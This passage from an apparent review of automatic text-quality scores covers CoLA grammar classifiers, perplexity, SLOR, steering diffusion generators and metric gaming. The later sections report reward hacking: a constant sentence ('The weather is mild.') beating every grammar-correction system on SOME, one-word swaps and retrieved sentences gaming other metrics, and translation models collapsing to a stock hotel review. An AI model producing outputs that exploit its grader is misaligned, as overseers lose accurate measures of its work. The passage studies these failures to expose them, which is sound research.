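The classifier's output p estimates the probability that a sentence like the input, drawn from CoLA, is labelled "acceptable". It doesn't measure the degree of acceptability, because the labels are binary. A sentence with one small error and a string of gibberish should both score close to 0 if the classifier assigns both to the unacceptable class with high confidence.

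The classifier's score also depends on the proportion of acceptable sentences in CoLA. The odds that a CoLA sentence is acceptable are about 7 to 3, so a score of 0.5 means that evidence against the sentence has cut those odds by a factor of 2.3. In text where 95% of sentences are acceptable, the odds start at 19 to 1, and the same evidence would leave a probability of about 89% that the sentence is acceptable.

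### Agreement with the labels

A classifier that accepts every sentence in CoLA is right about 70% of the time, so accuracy can make a poor classifier look good. Researchers often report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) instead, which is the correlation between predicted and actual labels. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one whose predictions are unrelated to the labels.

The 2018 figures in the table of past results are from Warstadt and colleagues. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) trained the BERT classifiers for *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) used RoBERTa, a version of BERT with longer pretraining, in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*.

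| Judge | Year | MCC, same publications as training | MCC, other publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best classifier in the original paper | 2018 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| BERT, mean of 47 training runs | 2022 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| RoBERTa | 2023 | 0.70 | – |
| Five linguistics PhD students, average | 2018 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The students judged only 200 sentences, half from each group, so their figures are rough, but they did better on the unfamiliar publications than on the familiar ones, while the classifiers did worse. On the familiar publications, RoBERTa agreed with the labels slightly more than the students did. It had trained on thousands of examples by the same authors and may have learned some of their habits along with English.

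The size of the drop depends on which publications are unfamiliar. Warstadt and colleagues divided the 23 publications in five other ways and retrained their classifier each time. Its MCC was 0.05 to 0.16 lower on the unfamiliar publications in four cases and slightly higher in the fifth.

The labels aren't completely reliable either. The students' majority judgment differed from 13% of them. Warstadt and colleagues attribute one or two percentage points of this disagreement to errors in scanning the publications, and the rest to missing context or differences of dialect.

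*RoMe* (Rony, Kovriguina and colleagues, 2022) reported that a BERT classifier was 80.6% accurate on sentences from publications not used in its training. Accepting every sentence would have scored about 69%. The most recent comparison, *QFrCoLA* (Beauchemin and Khoury, 2025), tested language models on CoLA and seven similar collections in other languages. Models fine-tuned on the labels generally did well, but large language models that were only prompted for a verdict did worse on average than accepting every sentence. Their lower scores don't necessarily show that they knew less grammar, because answering such a question also requires knowing what "grammatical" means, as *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) points out.

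### Errors the classifiers missed

Warstadt and colleagues also generated sets of simple test sentences, each set built around one kind of error. The table compares their best type of classifier with a score calculated from an ordinary language model's word probabilities. CoLA was used only to set that score's cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable sentences.

| Kind of error | Example | MCC, CoLA classifier | MCC, word probabilities |
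|---|---|---|---|
| Word order | "Bo the book read" | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Question with an extra object | "What did John fry the potato?" | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Verb used in the wrong pattern | "The bubble blew" | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Subject–verb agreement | "My friends has to go" | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Reflexive pronoun | "I amused yourself" | −0.02 | 0.15 |

The classifier did better only on verb patterns, which linguists write about often and which are common in CoLA. It was poor at detecting agreement errors that any native speaker would notice. Warstadt and colleagues suspect that CoLA has too few of these, since only about 6% of its sentences contain errors in word forms. Later classifiers are much more accurate overall, but they learn from the same sentences, in which errors that interest linguists are more common than those people or machines usually make.

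Pretraining can fill some of these gaps. Warstadt and colleagues varied the training data from 100 sentences to the full set and found that 300 sentences were enough to teach the classifier much of what it learned from CoLA. They conclude that CoLA mostly teaches a network to use grammatical knowledge it already has. If so, what a classifier misses depends at least as much on the pretrained language model as on the labels.

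### Similar accuracy from different cues

Two classifiers can match the labels about equally well and still behave differently on other sentences. Two of the 2018 classifiers had similar MCCs on sentences from familiar publications (0.28 and 0.30) but scored 0.64 and 0.99 on the word-order test, possibly because their pretraining differed.

Juneja and colleagues ruled out that explanation by training 48 copies of the same BERT model on CoLA, changing only the order of the training sentences. They then tested weights between those of two trained copies. If these in-between weights make much worse predictions than either copy, the two copies have probably found different solutions. This happened between one copy and each of the other 47. That copy's MCC on familiar publications was 0.600, close to the others' average of 0.601, but its MCC on unfamiliar publications was 0.576, the highest of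 all 48, compared with an average of 0.537 for the others.

One unusual copy isn't much evidence, because it would have had a 1 in 48 chance of coming first even if being cut off had nothing to do with performance. The experiment also doesn't show which cues that copy used. The same paper has stronger evidence from another task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On that task, the copies formed two groups with average accuracies of 84.4% and 83.9%. On pairs designed to catch models that only check for shared words, such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat", the first group was right 30% of the time and the second 10%.

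Jumelet and Zuidema looked for signs of sentence structure inside their RoBERTa classifier. They measured how strongly pairs of words jointly affected its output, then checked whether each word interacted most with the word it depends on grammatically, as "old" depends on "dog" in "the old dog barked". Their best method scored 0.76, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier seems to use grammatical structure, but either it uses other cues too or the methods miss part of what it does.

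Someone optimising a generator can therefore learn little from a good test result about which unusual sentences a classifier overrates. Retraining the classifier on the same data in a different order might change which sentences it overrates.

### Grammaticality, acceptability, fluency and sense

People use the score as a proxy for several qualities that usually occur together. A sentence is grammatical if it follows the rules of a grammar, acceptable if native speakers judge it to be well formed, and fluent if it reads naturally. These qualities are all distinct from whether the sentence makes sense.

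Noam Chomsky's 1957 example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", is grammatical but meaningless. CoLA's criteria conflict on how to label it. The corpus excludes sentences that are odd only because of how the world works, but it labels "Kim persuaded it to rain" unacceptable because persuading requires someone to persuade. Sleeping arguably requires something that can sleep in the same way. A classifier trained on CoLA might therefore give Chomsky's sentence a low score even though it is grammatical.

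A good CoLA classifier should give a high score to "It is the case that the capital that France has is Paris", which is clumsy but grammatical. Linguists have no reason to mark it as unacceptable, and CoLA contains other awkward sentences labelled acceptable, such as "The men would have been all working". The classifier should also give a high score to "The capital of France is Rome", because the labels don't depend on whether a sentence is true.

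Language models can also learn a construction's form without its meaning. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) found this with "let alone" in models trained on about as much text as a person encounters. "He can't walk, let alone run" and "He can't run, let alone walk" are both grammatical, but only the first makes sense.

The fragment "On Tuesday" is a good answer to "When are you leaving?" A classifier can't learn this from CoLA, because CoLA's makers turned fragments into full sentences. The classifier also isn't given the question. If it gives the fragment a low score, optimising a chatbot against it would favour stiff replies such as "I am leaving on Tuesday".

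The classifier was trained to give one probability for one sentence, so it is unclear what its score for a whole paragraph should mean. Suppose a paragraph has 20 sentences, each with an independent 98% chance of being acceptable. The chance that all of them are acceptable is 67%, while their average probability is 98%, and nothing in the training data determines which of these the classifier should give. Scoring the sentences separately and averaging avoids the ambiguity, but then a paragraph that repeats "They can sing" 20 times scores the same as the sentence alone.

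### Perplexity and SLOR

Fluency scores can also come directly from a language model, without any labels. The simplest is perplexity. If p(S) is the probability that the model assigns to a sentence S with |S| words, then

perplexity = exp(−log p(S) / |S|).

Lower perplexity means more predictable text, which is often fluent. But *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) found that short texts tend to score worse than long ones, that repetition improves the score, and that punctuation can change it a lot. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), the passages with the lowest perplexity were a repetitive one and a very simple one, and the passage with the highest perplexity was well formed but used the word "carrot" in an unusual way.

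The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, corrects for rare words:

SLOR(S) = [log p(S) − log u(S)] / |S|.

Here u(S) is the product of the words' overall frequencies. Kann, Rothe and Filippova (2018), in *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation*, illustrate its effect with "He is a citizen of France" and "He is a citizen of Tuvalu", which are equally fluent. Suppose "France" is one in every 10,000 words of ordinary text and "Tuvalu" one in a million, and that after "He is a citizen of" the model gives them probabilities of 1 in 50 and 1 in 5,000. The perplexity of the Tuvalu sentence is then about 2.2 times as high. But the context makes each name 200 times as likely as usual, so the two sentences have the same SLOR.

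SLOR still can't correct for unusual meanings. Hu and colleagues explain why with a model in which a writer picks a message and then usually expresses it grammatically, but makes an error with a small probability ε. If there are K possible errors, the correct sentence is about K/ε times as probable as any one version with a single mistake, or 1,000 times as probable when ε = 0.01 and K = 10. This factor is the same for every message, so comparing two versions of one sentence is a fair test of grammar. But a faulty version of a common message can easily be more probable than a correct version of a rare one, so comparing unrelated sentences is not a fair test. GPT-2, for example, gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. Tests on 280,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences supported this explanation,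 as probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences were unrelated.

### Ratings of machine-written text

Kann and colleagues tested these measures on 2,955 sentences that four computer programs had made by shortening longer texts. Human raters had scored each sentence's fluency from 1 to 3. SLOR's correlation with their ratings was 0.45, compared with 0.40 for the average log-probability per word and 0.33 for perplexity. ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with human-written versions, reached 0.43 but needed three to five of those versions for each text.

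A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ratings. Among sentences from the same program, SLOR's correlation fell to between 0.26 and 0.36, partly because those sentences were more alike in quality. These lower correlations matter for optimisation, which compares outputs from the same generator. The raters also often disagreed, sometimes about whether the problem with a sentence such as "In Forster's A Passage to India is created" was its fluency or its content. SLOR's advantage may also depend on the language model, since *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) found that SLOR didn't perform well with the models it tested.

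Rony and colleagues' metric, RoMe, provides some indirect evidence about CoLA classifiers because it combines one's probability with two measures of similarity to a reference text. On 100 chatbot replies, adding the classifier raised the metric's correlation with human judgements only slightly, from 0.69 to 0.70, but the similarity measures may already have captured some of the same faults. The classifier gave the crudely repetitive "Elon elon elon elon founded tesla tesla tesla" a probability of only 0.17. Perplexity can reward repetition, so the two kinds of score have different weaknesses.

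### Text that CoLA doesn't contain

CoLA contains no machine-written text. Most of its unacceptable sentences have one deliberate error, whereas a generator may make several errors at once, change topic halfway through a sentence or string together phrases that don't belong together. The classifier's scores for such text are extrapolated from linguists' labels on simpler examples.

Warstadt and colleagues' best classifier had some exposure to machine-written text before it was trained on CoLA, because its main network first learned to tell real sentences from fake ones, which were either shuffled or written by a language model. The BERT classifiers of Juneja and colleagues and Rony and colleagues had no such step between ordinary pretraining and training on CoLA. *RuCoLA* (2022), the Russian counterpart of CoLA, includes machine translations and machine-written paraphrases with human labels,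 because it was intended to help improve text generators. These sentences are in the validation and test data, so they can reveal a classifier's errors on machine-written text but don't train it to avoid them.

Neither collection contains text optimised to score highly on the classifier. Like the freak pictures in the earlier example, the faulty sentences that it scores highly may be too rare to appear in an ordinary sample. To collect them, developers would have to optimise a generator against the classifier and ask people to label the results.

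## Steering text generators with a grammaticality score

In 2025, three groups of researchers used CoLA classifiers to steer text generators. They wanted to show that their search methods could raise a score efficiently, and used acceptability as one of several test rewards, along with sentiment and toxicity. They measured success mainly by the classifier's own score, so the experiments show how easily a search can raise that score but provide much less evidence about whether the texts improved.

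### Filling in the blanks

All three groups used masked diffusion language models, which write a text by filling in blanks. The program starts with a prompt such as "The lake", followed by a fixed number of blanks. At each step, the model gives probabilities for the word in every blank, and the program fills in some of the blanks, until none remain. The experiments used MDLM, which has 110 million parameters, and LLaDA, which has 8 billion.

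This procedure makes grammatical errors likely because the program chooses words for different blanks independently within a step. Suppose one blank is equally likely to be "train" or "trains" and the next is equally likely to be "is" or "are". If the program fills in both at once, half of the results will have an agreement error. The standard version can't change a word once it has been filled in, so the error stays. A variant called ReMDM can correct such errors because it turns some words back into blanks.

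### Choosing among unfinished texts

Best-of-n applies the classifier only to finished texts. Other methods apply it during generation. Because the classifier is designed for complete texts, the program temporarily fills in the remaining blanks, scores the result and then restores the blanks.

Particle resampling copies promising unfinished texts and drops poor ones, as it does with images. After a step, the program gives each of k texts the weight

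exp(λ · (new score − old score)),

where λ is the optimisation pressure, and draws k texts at random in proportion to these weights. Dang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Refinement*, added the option of repeating the whole process, with one text from the previous pass competing against the new ones.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Reward-Aligned Search for TREASURE in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, used tree search. At each step, their program picks one blank in each unfinished text and makes several copies with different words in that position. It scores all the copies and keeps the best few. For scoring, it fills each remaining blank with the most probable word. They prove that this score differs from the average score of random completions by at most

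β · Σ (1 − probability of the most probable word),

where the sum runs over the remaining blanks and β is the most that changing one word can change the score. For grammar, this guarantee is weak. One wrong word can take a sentence's acceptability from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so β is close to 1. With 20 blanks and 80% confidence in each, the bound is about 4, on a score that can't exceed 1.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Test-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion Through Iterative Refinement*, revise the same text repeatedly. Their program blanks out some words, fills them in again and accepts the revision with probability

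min(1, exp(λ · (new score − old score))).

With λ set to 10, a revision that lowers acceptability from 0.9 to 0.7 still has a 14% chance of being accepted. Occasionally accepting a worse version lets the search move on from a text that no single revision can improve.

These revisions improve grammar most when they are made late in the process. When Lee and colleagues revised MDLM's texts at a single early point, acceptability was 23%. It was 87% when they used the same amount of computation near the end, slightly better than the 83% from spreading the revisions evenly. But evenly spread revisions gave better perplexity, at 18.4 compared with 39.5 for late ones (lower is better). Perhaps an agreement error is easy to repair once the surrounding words are in place, whereas perplexity depends on every word in the text.

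### From 26% to 98%

Yu and colleagues generated 128-token texts with MDLM, 20 for each of 15 prompts. The table gives CoLA acceptability in percent by the number of generator calls per step.

| Method | 1 call | 2 calls | 4 calls | 8 calls | 16 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.6 | – | – | – | – |
| Best-of-n | – | 43.2 | 63.6 | 73.1 | 77.6 |
| Particle resampling | – | 46.0 | 66.6 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
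| Tree search | – | 77.7 | 84.2 | 93.3 | 98.4 |

Tree search takes only 128 steps, compared with 1,000 for the other methods, but it uses more computation to run the classifier, which Yu and colleagues don't count. With two texts and five copies of each, a setting they mention in one of their tests, tree search scores ten candidates at almost every step, or nearly 1,300 in total, compared with two for best-of-two. Much of tree search's advantage may therefore come from optimising harder against the classifier.

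Best-of-n does much better on shorter texts. Dang and colleagues used MDLM to write texts of at most 50 tokens, and best-of-16 reached 96.9%. Particle resampling with randomly filled blanks reached 76.2% with 16 texts and 83.1% with 64. Switching to ReMDM and filling the blanks with more likely words raised the 64-text result to 97.5%, and their own method reached 99.1%. With LLaDA, Lee and colleagues found that best-of-n raised acceptability more than their repeated revisions did. They suggest that LLaDA's texts were already well formed, leaving less for revisions to correct.

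More computation sometimes lowered acceptability. In another test by Dang and colleagues, with 128-token texts, acceptability fell from 89.7% with 32 parallel texts to 78.7% with 256, although the sentiment and toxicity scores stayed above 90%. They suggest using several passes when adding parallel texts stops helping. But with 256 texts in total, acceptability was between 73% and 80% however they divided the texts among passes. The winner's curse may explain the drop. A larger set of unfinished texts is more likely to contain one whose provisional score is much too high, and resampling then fills the set with copies of it.

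### Why variety need not fall

Acceptability figures don't measure variety, but a generator can reach high acceptability without losing much of it. Suppose the classifier accepts a quarter of the base model's texts, roughly MDLM's starting rate in Yu and colleagues' experiment. Discarding the rest raises acceptability to 100% and multiplies the probability of each accepted text by four. The accepted texts therefore keep their original proportions, and the KL divergence from the base model is log 4, or about 1.4 nats.

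When the score is a probability, raising it also has little effect once it is high. At λ = 10, raising acceptability from 0.97 to 0.99 multiplies a text's relative weight by only 1.2. If the score were the log-odds, the same change would raise it from about 3.5 to 4.6 and multiply the weight by more than 70,000. Two developers using the same classifier can therefore apply very different amounts of optimisation pressure if one uses the probability and the other uses the log-odds.

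Tree search lacks this protection because it keeps the highest-scoring candidates even when their lead is small. Its 98.4% could come from varied texts or from minor variations on a few safe sentences.

The sample texts that Lee and colleagues steered with CoLA cover different subjects and are mostly grammatical. One, about journalists, uses the non-word "cofficial" twice. CoLA excludes sentences with invented words, so it provides no labelled examples of this fault for training a classifier.

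### Low perplexity through repetition

Perplexity can keep improving long after acceptability has levelled off. When Yu and colleagues made GPT-2's perplexity the reward, tree search lowered it from 80.6 to 5.1, which means GPT-2 gave each token a typical probability of about one in five. The texts with 98.4% acceptability came from a different run.

Repetition is an easy way to lower perplexity. Suppose a 128-word text repeats the same ten-word phrase, and a language model gives each word a probability of 1 in 80 the first time and 0.9 in every repetition. The perplexity of the whole text is then about 1.6, although repeating the phrase doesn't make it more fluent. Yu and colleagues' low perplexity is therefore not enough to tell whether their texts were repetitive.

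Generators can also get low perplexities by accident. In 2024, Kaiwen Zheng and colleagues found that limited numerical precision during sampling from masked diffusion models made likely tokens even more likely. The texts used a smaller variety of tokens, which made their perplexity look better.

Measuring perplexity with a different model is only a partial safeguard. Lee and colleagues steered with the smallest version of GPT-2 and measured perplexity with the largest, which should expose texts that exploit a peculiarity of the small model. But repeated phrases are predictable for both models, so repetitive text can still score well.

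### Four imperfect scores

Sargood and colleagues used CoLA as one of four scores in an October 2026 experiment with a method they call MARTINI. Their target was a distribution of texts tilted towards low perplexity under the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. To imitate a quality that is impractical to measure during generation, they limited the feedback to either the perplexities of 256 texts or 256 rankings of eight texts each. They used this feedback to combine the four scores, which are easier to compute, into an estimate of the target.

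Two of the scores are the average log-probabilities that BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller version of it, give to the words in a text. The third is the log-odds of acceptability from a CoLA classifier. The fourth is token entropy,

H = −Σ f log f,

where f is the share of the text taken up by each distinct token. A text of 128 different tokens has an entropy of 4.9, while one that repeats a ten-token phrase has about 2.3.

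Sargood and colleagues added entropy because minimising perplexity tends to produce repetitive texts, and the other three scores do little to prevent this. BERT and DistilBERT estimate each word's probability from an input that includes the word itself and any nearby repetitions. A CoLA classifier scores acceptability, so an acceptable sentence need not score lower for appearing twice.

However, including entropy doesn't guarantee a penalty for repetition. The combination learns how to use each score from the perplexity feedback. If the repetitive texts in that feedback have low perplexity, the combination that best predicts the target may penalise high entropy.

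More feedback can improve the combination only up to a point. Sargood and colleagues show that

mean squared error = variance the four scores can't explain + error in combining them.

Better fitting reduces only the second term. When λ is small and the combined score has the same mean as the target score, the KL divergence between the target distribution and the one the combined score produces is about λ²/2 times this mean squared error.

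The steered generator writes 128 tokens in eight steps. After each step, the program moves the unfinished text twice along the gradient of the combined score. Each position in that text holds a blend of possible words, so the CoLA classifier receives a blend of their embeddings. This input is unlike any sentence in CoLA, so the classifier's gradient may be a poor guide to grammar.

### Harder steering, worse texts

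For comparison, Sargood and colleagues also steered with the single score that best matched the target in the feedback, which wasn't necessarily CoLA's. The table shows their results at the highest steering strength they report, along with results from two other methods. ParetoFlow searches for good trade-offs among the four scores instead of combining them into one estimate. Best-of-64 uses the target perplexity itself.

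| Method | Perplexity | Self-BLEU | Distinct texts out of 256 | Perplexity mismatch | Energy distance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 94.5 | 0.232 | 256 | 0.38 | 0.0006 | 1.00 |
| Best single score | 108.4 | 0.216 | 256 | 0.78 | 0.0025 | 1.15 |
| Linear combination | 84.8 | 0.256 | 256 | 0.12 | 0.0017 | 0.99 |
| ParetoFlow | 84.6 | 0.970 | 133 | 0.27 | 0.0838 | 3.74 |
| Best-of-64 | 49.4 | 0.987 | 17 | 20.3 | 0.1330 | 2.22 |

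Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences the generated texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. Perplexity mismatch estimates the KL divergence between the distributions of perplexity scores for the target and the generated texts, while energy distance compares the embeddings of the two. Cost is perplexity relative to no steering, multiplied by relative self-BLEU if self-BLEU has risen. Lower values are better for perplexity mismatch, energy distance and cost.

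Steering hard with the best single score made both the perplexity mismatch and the cost worse than without steering. Perplexity rose from 94.5 to 108.4, so if low perplexity is the true reward, this is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Repetition wasn't the cause, because self-BLEU fell slightly. The weakest setting brought a tiny improvement, but every stronger setting made the mismatch worse than without steering.

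The linear combination lowered perplexity by 10%, but self-BLEU rose by almost the same proportion, so the cost fell by only about 1%. Its energy distance was lower than the base model's at a weaker setting, but nearly three times as high as the base model's at the strongest. The texts as a whole therefore moved further from the target even though their perplexity scores kept getting closer to it.

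ParetoFlow reached nearly the same perplexity as the linear combination, but almost half of the texts it generated were duplicates, a problem that comparing perplexity alone would have missed.

Best-of-64 left only 17 distinct texts, probably more because of how the experiment was set up than because of perplexity. That is almost exactly the number expected if the program drew every set of 64 candidates from the same pool of 256 texts. Drawing new candidates for each output would avoid most exact duplicates.

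With the single score and the combination, all 256 texts stayed distinct, but the steering was weak. Sargood and colleagues tried strengths up to 32 times as high but report only the lower range, where the differences between methods were clearest. The target was also mild, with weights spread over 2,048 sample texts so widely that they were equivalent to 1,155 equally weighted ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show that texts stay varied under strong optimisation.

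It also does not show that the steered texts read well. One example from MARTINI contains "some parents in staff will be told to do, the has investment". The base model's texts were also often incoherent, and no human readers compared the two sets of texts.

### Training with a grammar reward

All these methods leave the generator's weights unchanged. Researchers have also trained paraphrase generators with rewards that include a fluency score from a CoLA classifier. A paraphrase must preserve the original's meaning, so fluency can only be part of the reward.

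In 2024, Roth and colleagues had to revise such a multi-part reward repeatedly because the model exploited its parts, for instance by ignoring grammar. Adding a grammar score doesn't prevent this unless the score has enough weight. Suppose an ungrammatical sentence has a grammar score 0.9 lower than a grammatical one but gains 0.5 more from the rest of the reward. The grammar score needs a weight above 0.56 for the grammatical sentence to earn the higher total reward. The necessary weight can also rise during training, as the generator finds ungrammatical sentences that score higher on the other parts.

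Very little direct evidence exists about long training against a CoLA classifier alone. The classifier doesn't receive the prompt, so a generator could score best by answering every prompt with the same highly rated sentence, as happened with pictures and the aesthetic predictor. Using a probability as the score, which can't exceed 1, may not prevent this. GRPO divides differences in reward by their spread within a group of outputs, so even when all the texts score between 0.97 and 0.99, those tiny differences can drive updates as large as those earlier in training. A KL penalty or stopping early might prevent collapse, but nobody seems to have published a run long enough to test this.

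## One sentence that outscores every grammar-correction system

In automatic grammar correction, researchers searched for a single sentence that would score well as the answer to every input, and found one. A correction system takes a sentence, often written by someone learning English, and corrects it. For example, it might change "You will be interesting in this job?" to "Will you be interested in this job?"

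### Scoring without an answer key

Researchers traditionally score a correction by comparing it with a reference, which is a correction written by an expert. But most faulty sentences can be repaired in several ways. "Would you be interested in this job?" is also a good correction, but it would lose marks if the expert had written "Will". *There's No Comparison* (Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault, 2016) raised this objection and showed that automatic scores, called metrics, could agree strongly with human judgement without any references.

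SOME, which Yoshimura and colleagues published in 2020, is a metric of this kind. It uses three BERT models trained on human ratings:

SOME = 0.55 × grammaticality + 0.43 × fluency + 0.02 × meaning preservation.

The first two models look only at the corrected sentence, and the third compares it with the original. The raters' scores of 1 to 4 are rescaled to 0 to 1. On SEEDA, a benchmark that ranks 14 correction systems, SOME's rank correlation with human judgement is above 0.95. However, *Reliability Crisis of Reference-free Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2025) points out that such tests include only systems that make a reasonable attempt at the task.

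### "The weather is mild."

Goto and colleagues ignored the meaning term and computed the other two for 1,157,370 corrected sentences from a standard training set. The highest-scoring sentence was "The weather is mild." They then submitted it as the correction for all 4,384 sentences in a test set. Its average SOME score was 1.013, while ten recent correction systems scored between 0.829 and 0.846. Its lead over the best system, T5-11B, is about ten times the gap between the best and worst systems.

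As a correction of the question about the job, it scores

0.55 × 1.031 + 0.43 × 1.012 + 0.02 × 0.431 = 0.567 + 0.435 + 0.009 = 1.011.

Grammaticality and fluency exceed 1 because the models can predict ratings above the top of the raters' scale. The meaning score of 0.431 is high for a sentence about the weather, and the average of 1.013 implies a typical meaning score of roughly 0.5. A stricter meaning model would hardly have helped, because the total would still be 1.002 with a meaning score of zero.

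The weights explain why. Going from perfect preservation of meaning to none lowers the score by 0.02. A gain of 0.036 in grammaticality, about a tenth of a point on the raters' scale, makes up for that. For T5-11B to match the sentence's score, meaning would need a weight of about 0.28, which is 14 times its actual weight. This assumes that T5-11B's corrections preserve the meaning perfectly and that the other two weights shrink in proportion.

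SOME uses the weights that worked best during its development. A tiny weight for meaning may well be right for comparing ordinary systems, which seldom change the meaning much and so differ little in their meaning scores. But it gives no protection against a system that discards the meaning altogether.

SOME has weaknesses beyond its handling of meaning. *Evaluation of really good grammatical error correction* (2023) cites Islam and Magnani's 2021 finding that SOME gives a very positive score to "He He He He He." as a correction of "He is going school."

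### Scribendi and IMPARA

Islam and Magnani's metric, Scribendi, gives a correction 1 point if it lowers the sentence's perplexity under GPT-2 and still closely resembles the original in its letters or words. An unchanged sentence gets 0 and anything else gets −1. Goto and colleagues wrote a program that replaces a single word with one of BERT's suggestions, trying each word in order until the score is 1. It changed one question about a job to "What will be interesting in this job?" This lowered the perplexity only from 225.2 to 221.8, but the size of the drop doesn't affect the score. The program scored 1 on 4,179 of the 4,384 sentences, while the best real system had a total score of 2,200.

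Scribendi can make the same mistake without an attack. *Grammatical Error Correction* (2022) notes that the metric can reward switching between "I saw a cat" and "I saw the cat", although both are correct.

IMPARA uses a learned model to rate the corrected sentence, but gives 0 unless the sentence's BERT embedding has a similarity above 0.9 to that of the original. To get past this filter, Goto and colleagues searched 3.6 million sentences for the 256 most similar to each input and kept the one with the highest score. For the job question, they kept "I hope it will be a suitable job for me", which barely passed with a similarity of 0.902. The method's average score was 0.911, compared with 0.763 for T5-11B.

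All three metrics check for meaning, but SOME gives the check almost no weight, and a sentence can pass Scribendi's check with similar wording and IMPARA's with a similar topic. Large language models prompted to grade corrections were also vulnerable to outputs written to influence them.

### Averaging the ranks

As a short-term fix, Goto and colleagues suggest ranking the systems separately on each metric and averaging the ranks. They tried this with the ten real systems and four adversarial ones, each designed to exploit one type of metric. The table shows some of the results, with the individual ranks calculated from the published scores.

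| System | SOME | Scribendi | IMPARA | Average rank | Place out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3.0 | 1 |
| Retrieved sentences (aimed at IMPARA) | 2 | 12 | 1 | 5.0 | 5 |
| One-word swaps (aimed at Scribendi) | 13 | 1 | 12 | 8.7 | 9 |
| "The weather is mild." (aimed at SOME) | 1 | 13 | 13 | 9.0 | 10, tied |
| GECToR-2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 10.7 | 12, tied |

No adversarial system comes first any more, but the retrieved sentences still beat six of the ten real systems, and the weather sentence beats two and ties with a third. One reason is that ranks ignore how badly a system scores. The weather sentence scores zero on IMPARA and the lowest possible total on Scribendi, but each counts only as 13th place, and its first place on SOME offsets much of this.

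The retrieved sentences were chosen to score well on IMPARA, but they also outscore every real system on SOME, with a score of 0.857. Goto and colleagues observe that each attack typically succeeds against only one metric, and this attack is the exception.

Goto and colleagues also tested a relative setting, which compares the systems' outputs sentence by sentence and infers a ranking from the wins and losses. When they averaged nine rankings, the three adversarial systems in the table fell to the last three places. The fourth adversarial system, aimed at language-model judges, came sixth, ahead of five real systems. Six of the nine rankings came from such judges, so a weakness they shared counted up to six times in the average.

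The results depend heavily on how ranks are combined. In the absolute setting, ordering systems by their median rank would put the retrieved sentences first overall. Ordering them by their worst rank would put all four adversarial systems level with or below the weakest real system. Using the worst rank therefore looks like a better defence, though none of the four was designed to do well on several metrics at once. Goto and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.

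### Stock sentences from training

Goto and colleagues knew how each metric worked and searched for outputs that would exploit it. They didn't train a correction system on SOME, so their experiment shows that a useless answer can score very highly, not that training would find it. A search can pick any sentence on its list, but few correction systems would turn a question about a job into a remark about the weather, so reinforcement learning would rarely have such an output to reward.

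In machine translation, training did find such answers. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) first trained translation models on pairs of sentences in the usual way, then fine-tuned them against one metric at a time, using 12 candidate translations of each source sentence. One metric was BLEURT, a BERT model trained on human ratings to score a translation against a reference.

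An English–German model trained to optimise BLEURT began translating unrelated sentences as a hotel review in clumsy German, praising the location and the obliging staff. Two versions of this review, which differ by one capital letter, made up 689 and 386 of the 3,003 test translations, or 36% in total. BLEURT rose by 15%, while BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with the reference, fell by 100%. The review scored 0.897 on BLEURT even when the reference was the letter "a".

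The model settled on a hotel review because the English–German training data contained many of them, so it could already produce such sentences easily. BLEURT's training data came from similar sources, and Yan and colleagues suspect this is why the metric scores hotel reviews too highly. Optimising a German–English model against BARTScore, a metric based on a language model's probabilities instead of human ratings, made it repeat "Mallorca!" over and over.

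The collapse depended on both the metric and the language. Training on BLEURT didn't cause it in translation into English, where several other metrics also improved. Training on COMET, another learned metric, didn't produce stock sentences either, although BLEU fell by 15% in the English–German model. That doesn't necessarily mean the translations got worse, since a good translation can use different words from the reference.

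Yan and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a second metric to the reward. They measured variety by the entropy of the test translations. After training on BLEURT alone, it was 6.58 bits, equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences. Adding either COMET or BERTScore, which compares the words of the translation and the reference, raised it to 11.55 bits. This is the maximum for a test set of 3,003 sentences (log₂ 3,003), so practically every source sentence had its own translation again.

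Entropy doesn't show that those translations were correct. When BLEURT and COMET were used together, scores on a third metric, UniTE, also rose by about 14.5%. But UniTE and COMET are built on the same pretrained model, and Yan and colleagues found that metrics with this in common tend to agree.

### Repeating the source

More recently, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve translation into languages with few existing translations to learn from. In *Mending the Holes*, they report that training only on metrics that don't use a reference translation could lead a model to repeat the source sentence. The metric they used, MetricX, runs from −25 (worst) to 0 (best). In one English-to-Chinese example, it gave −2.36 to a Korean translation and −3.08 to an English paraphrase.

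Their solution was to set the reward to −25 if the output is in the wrong language, and otherwise to

MetricX + 20 × word coverage.

A program matches words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation. If P is the share of the translation's words that have a match and R is the share of the source's words that do, coverage is 2PR / (P + R). Omissions lower R and additions lower P. Coverage contributes up to 20 points alongside MetricX's range of 25, a far larger share of the score than meaning has in SOME.

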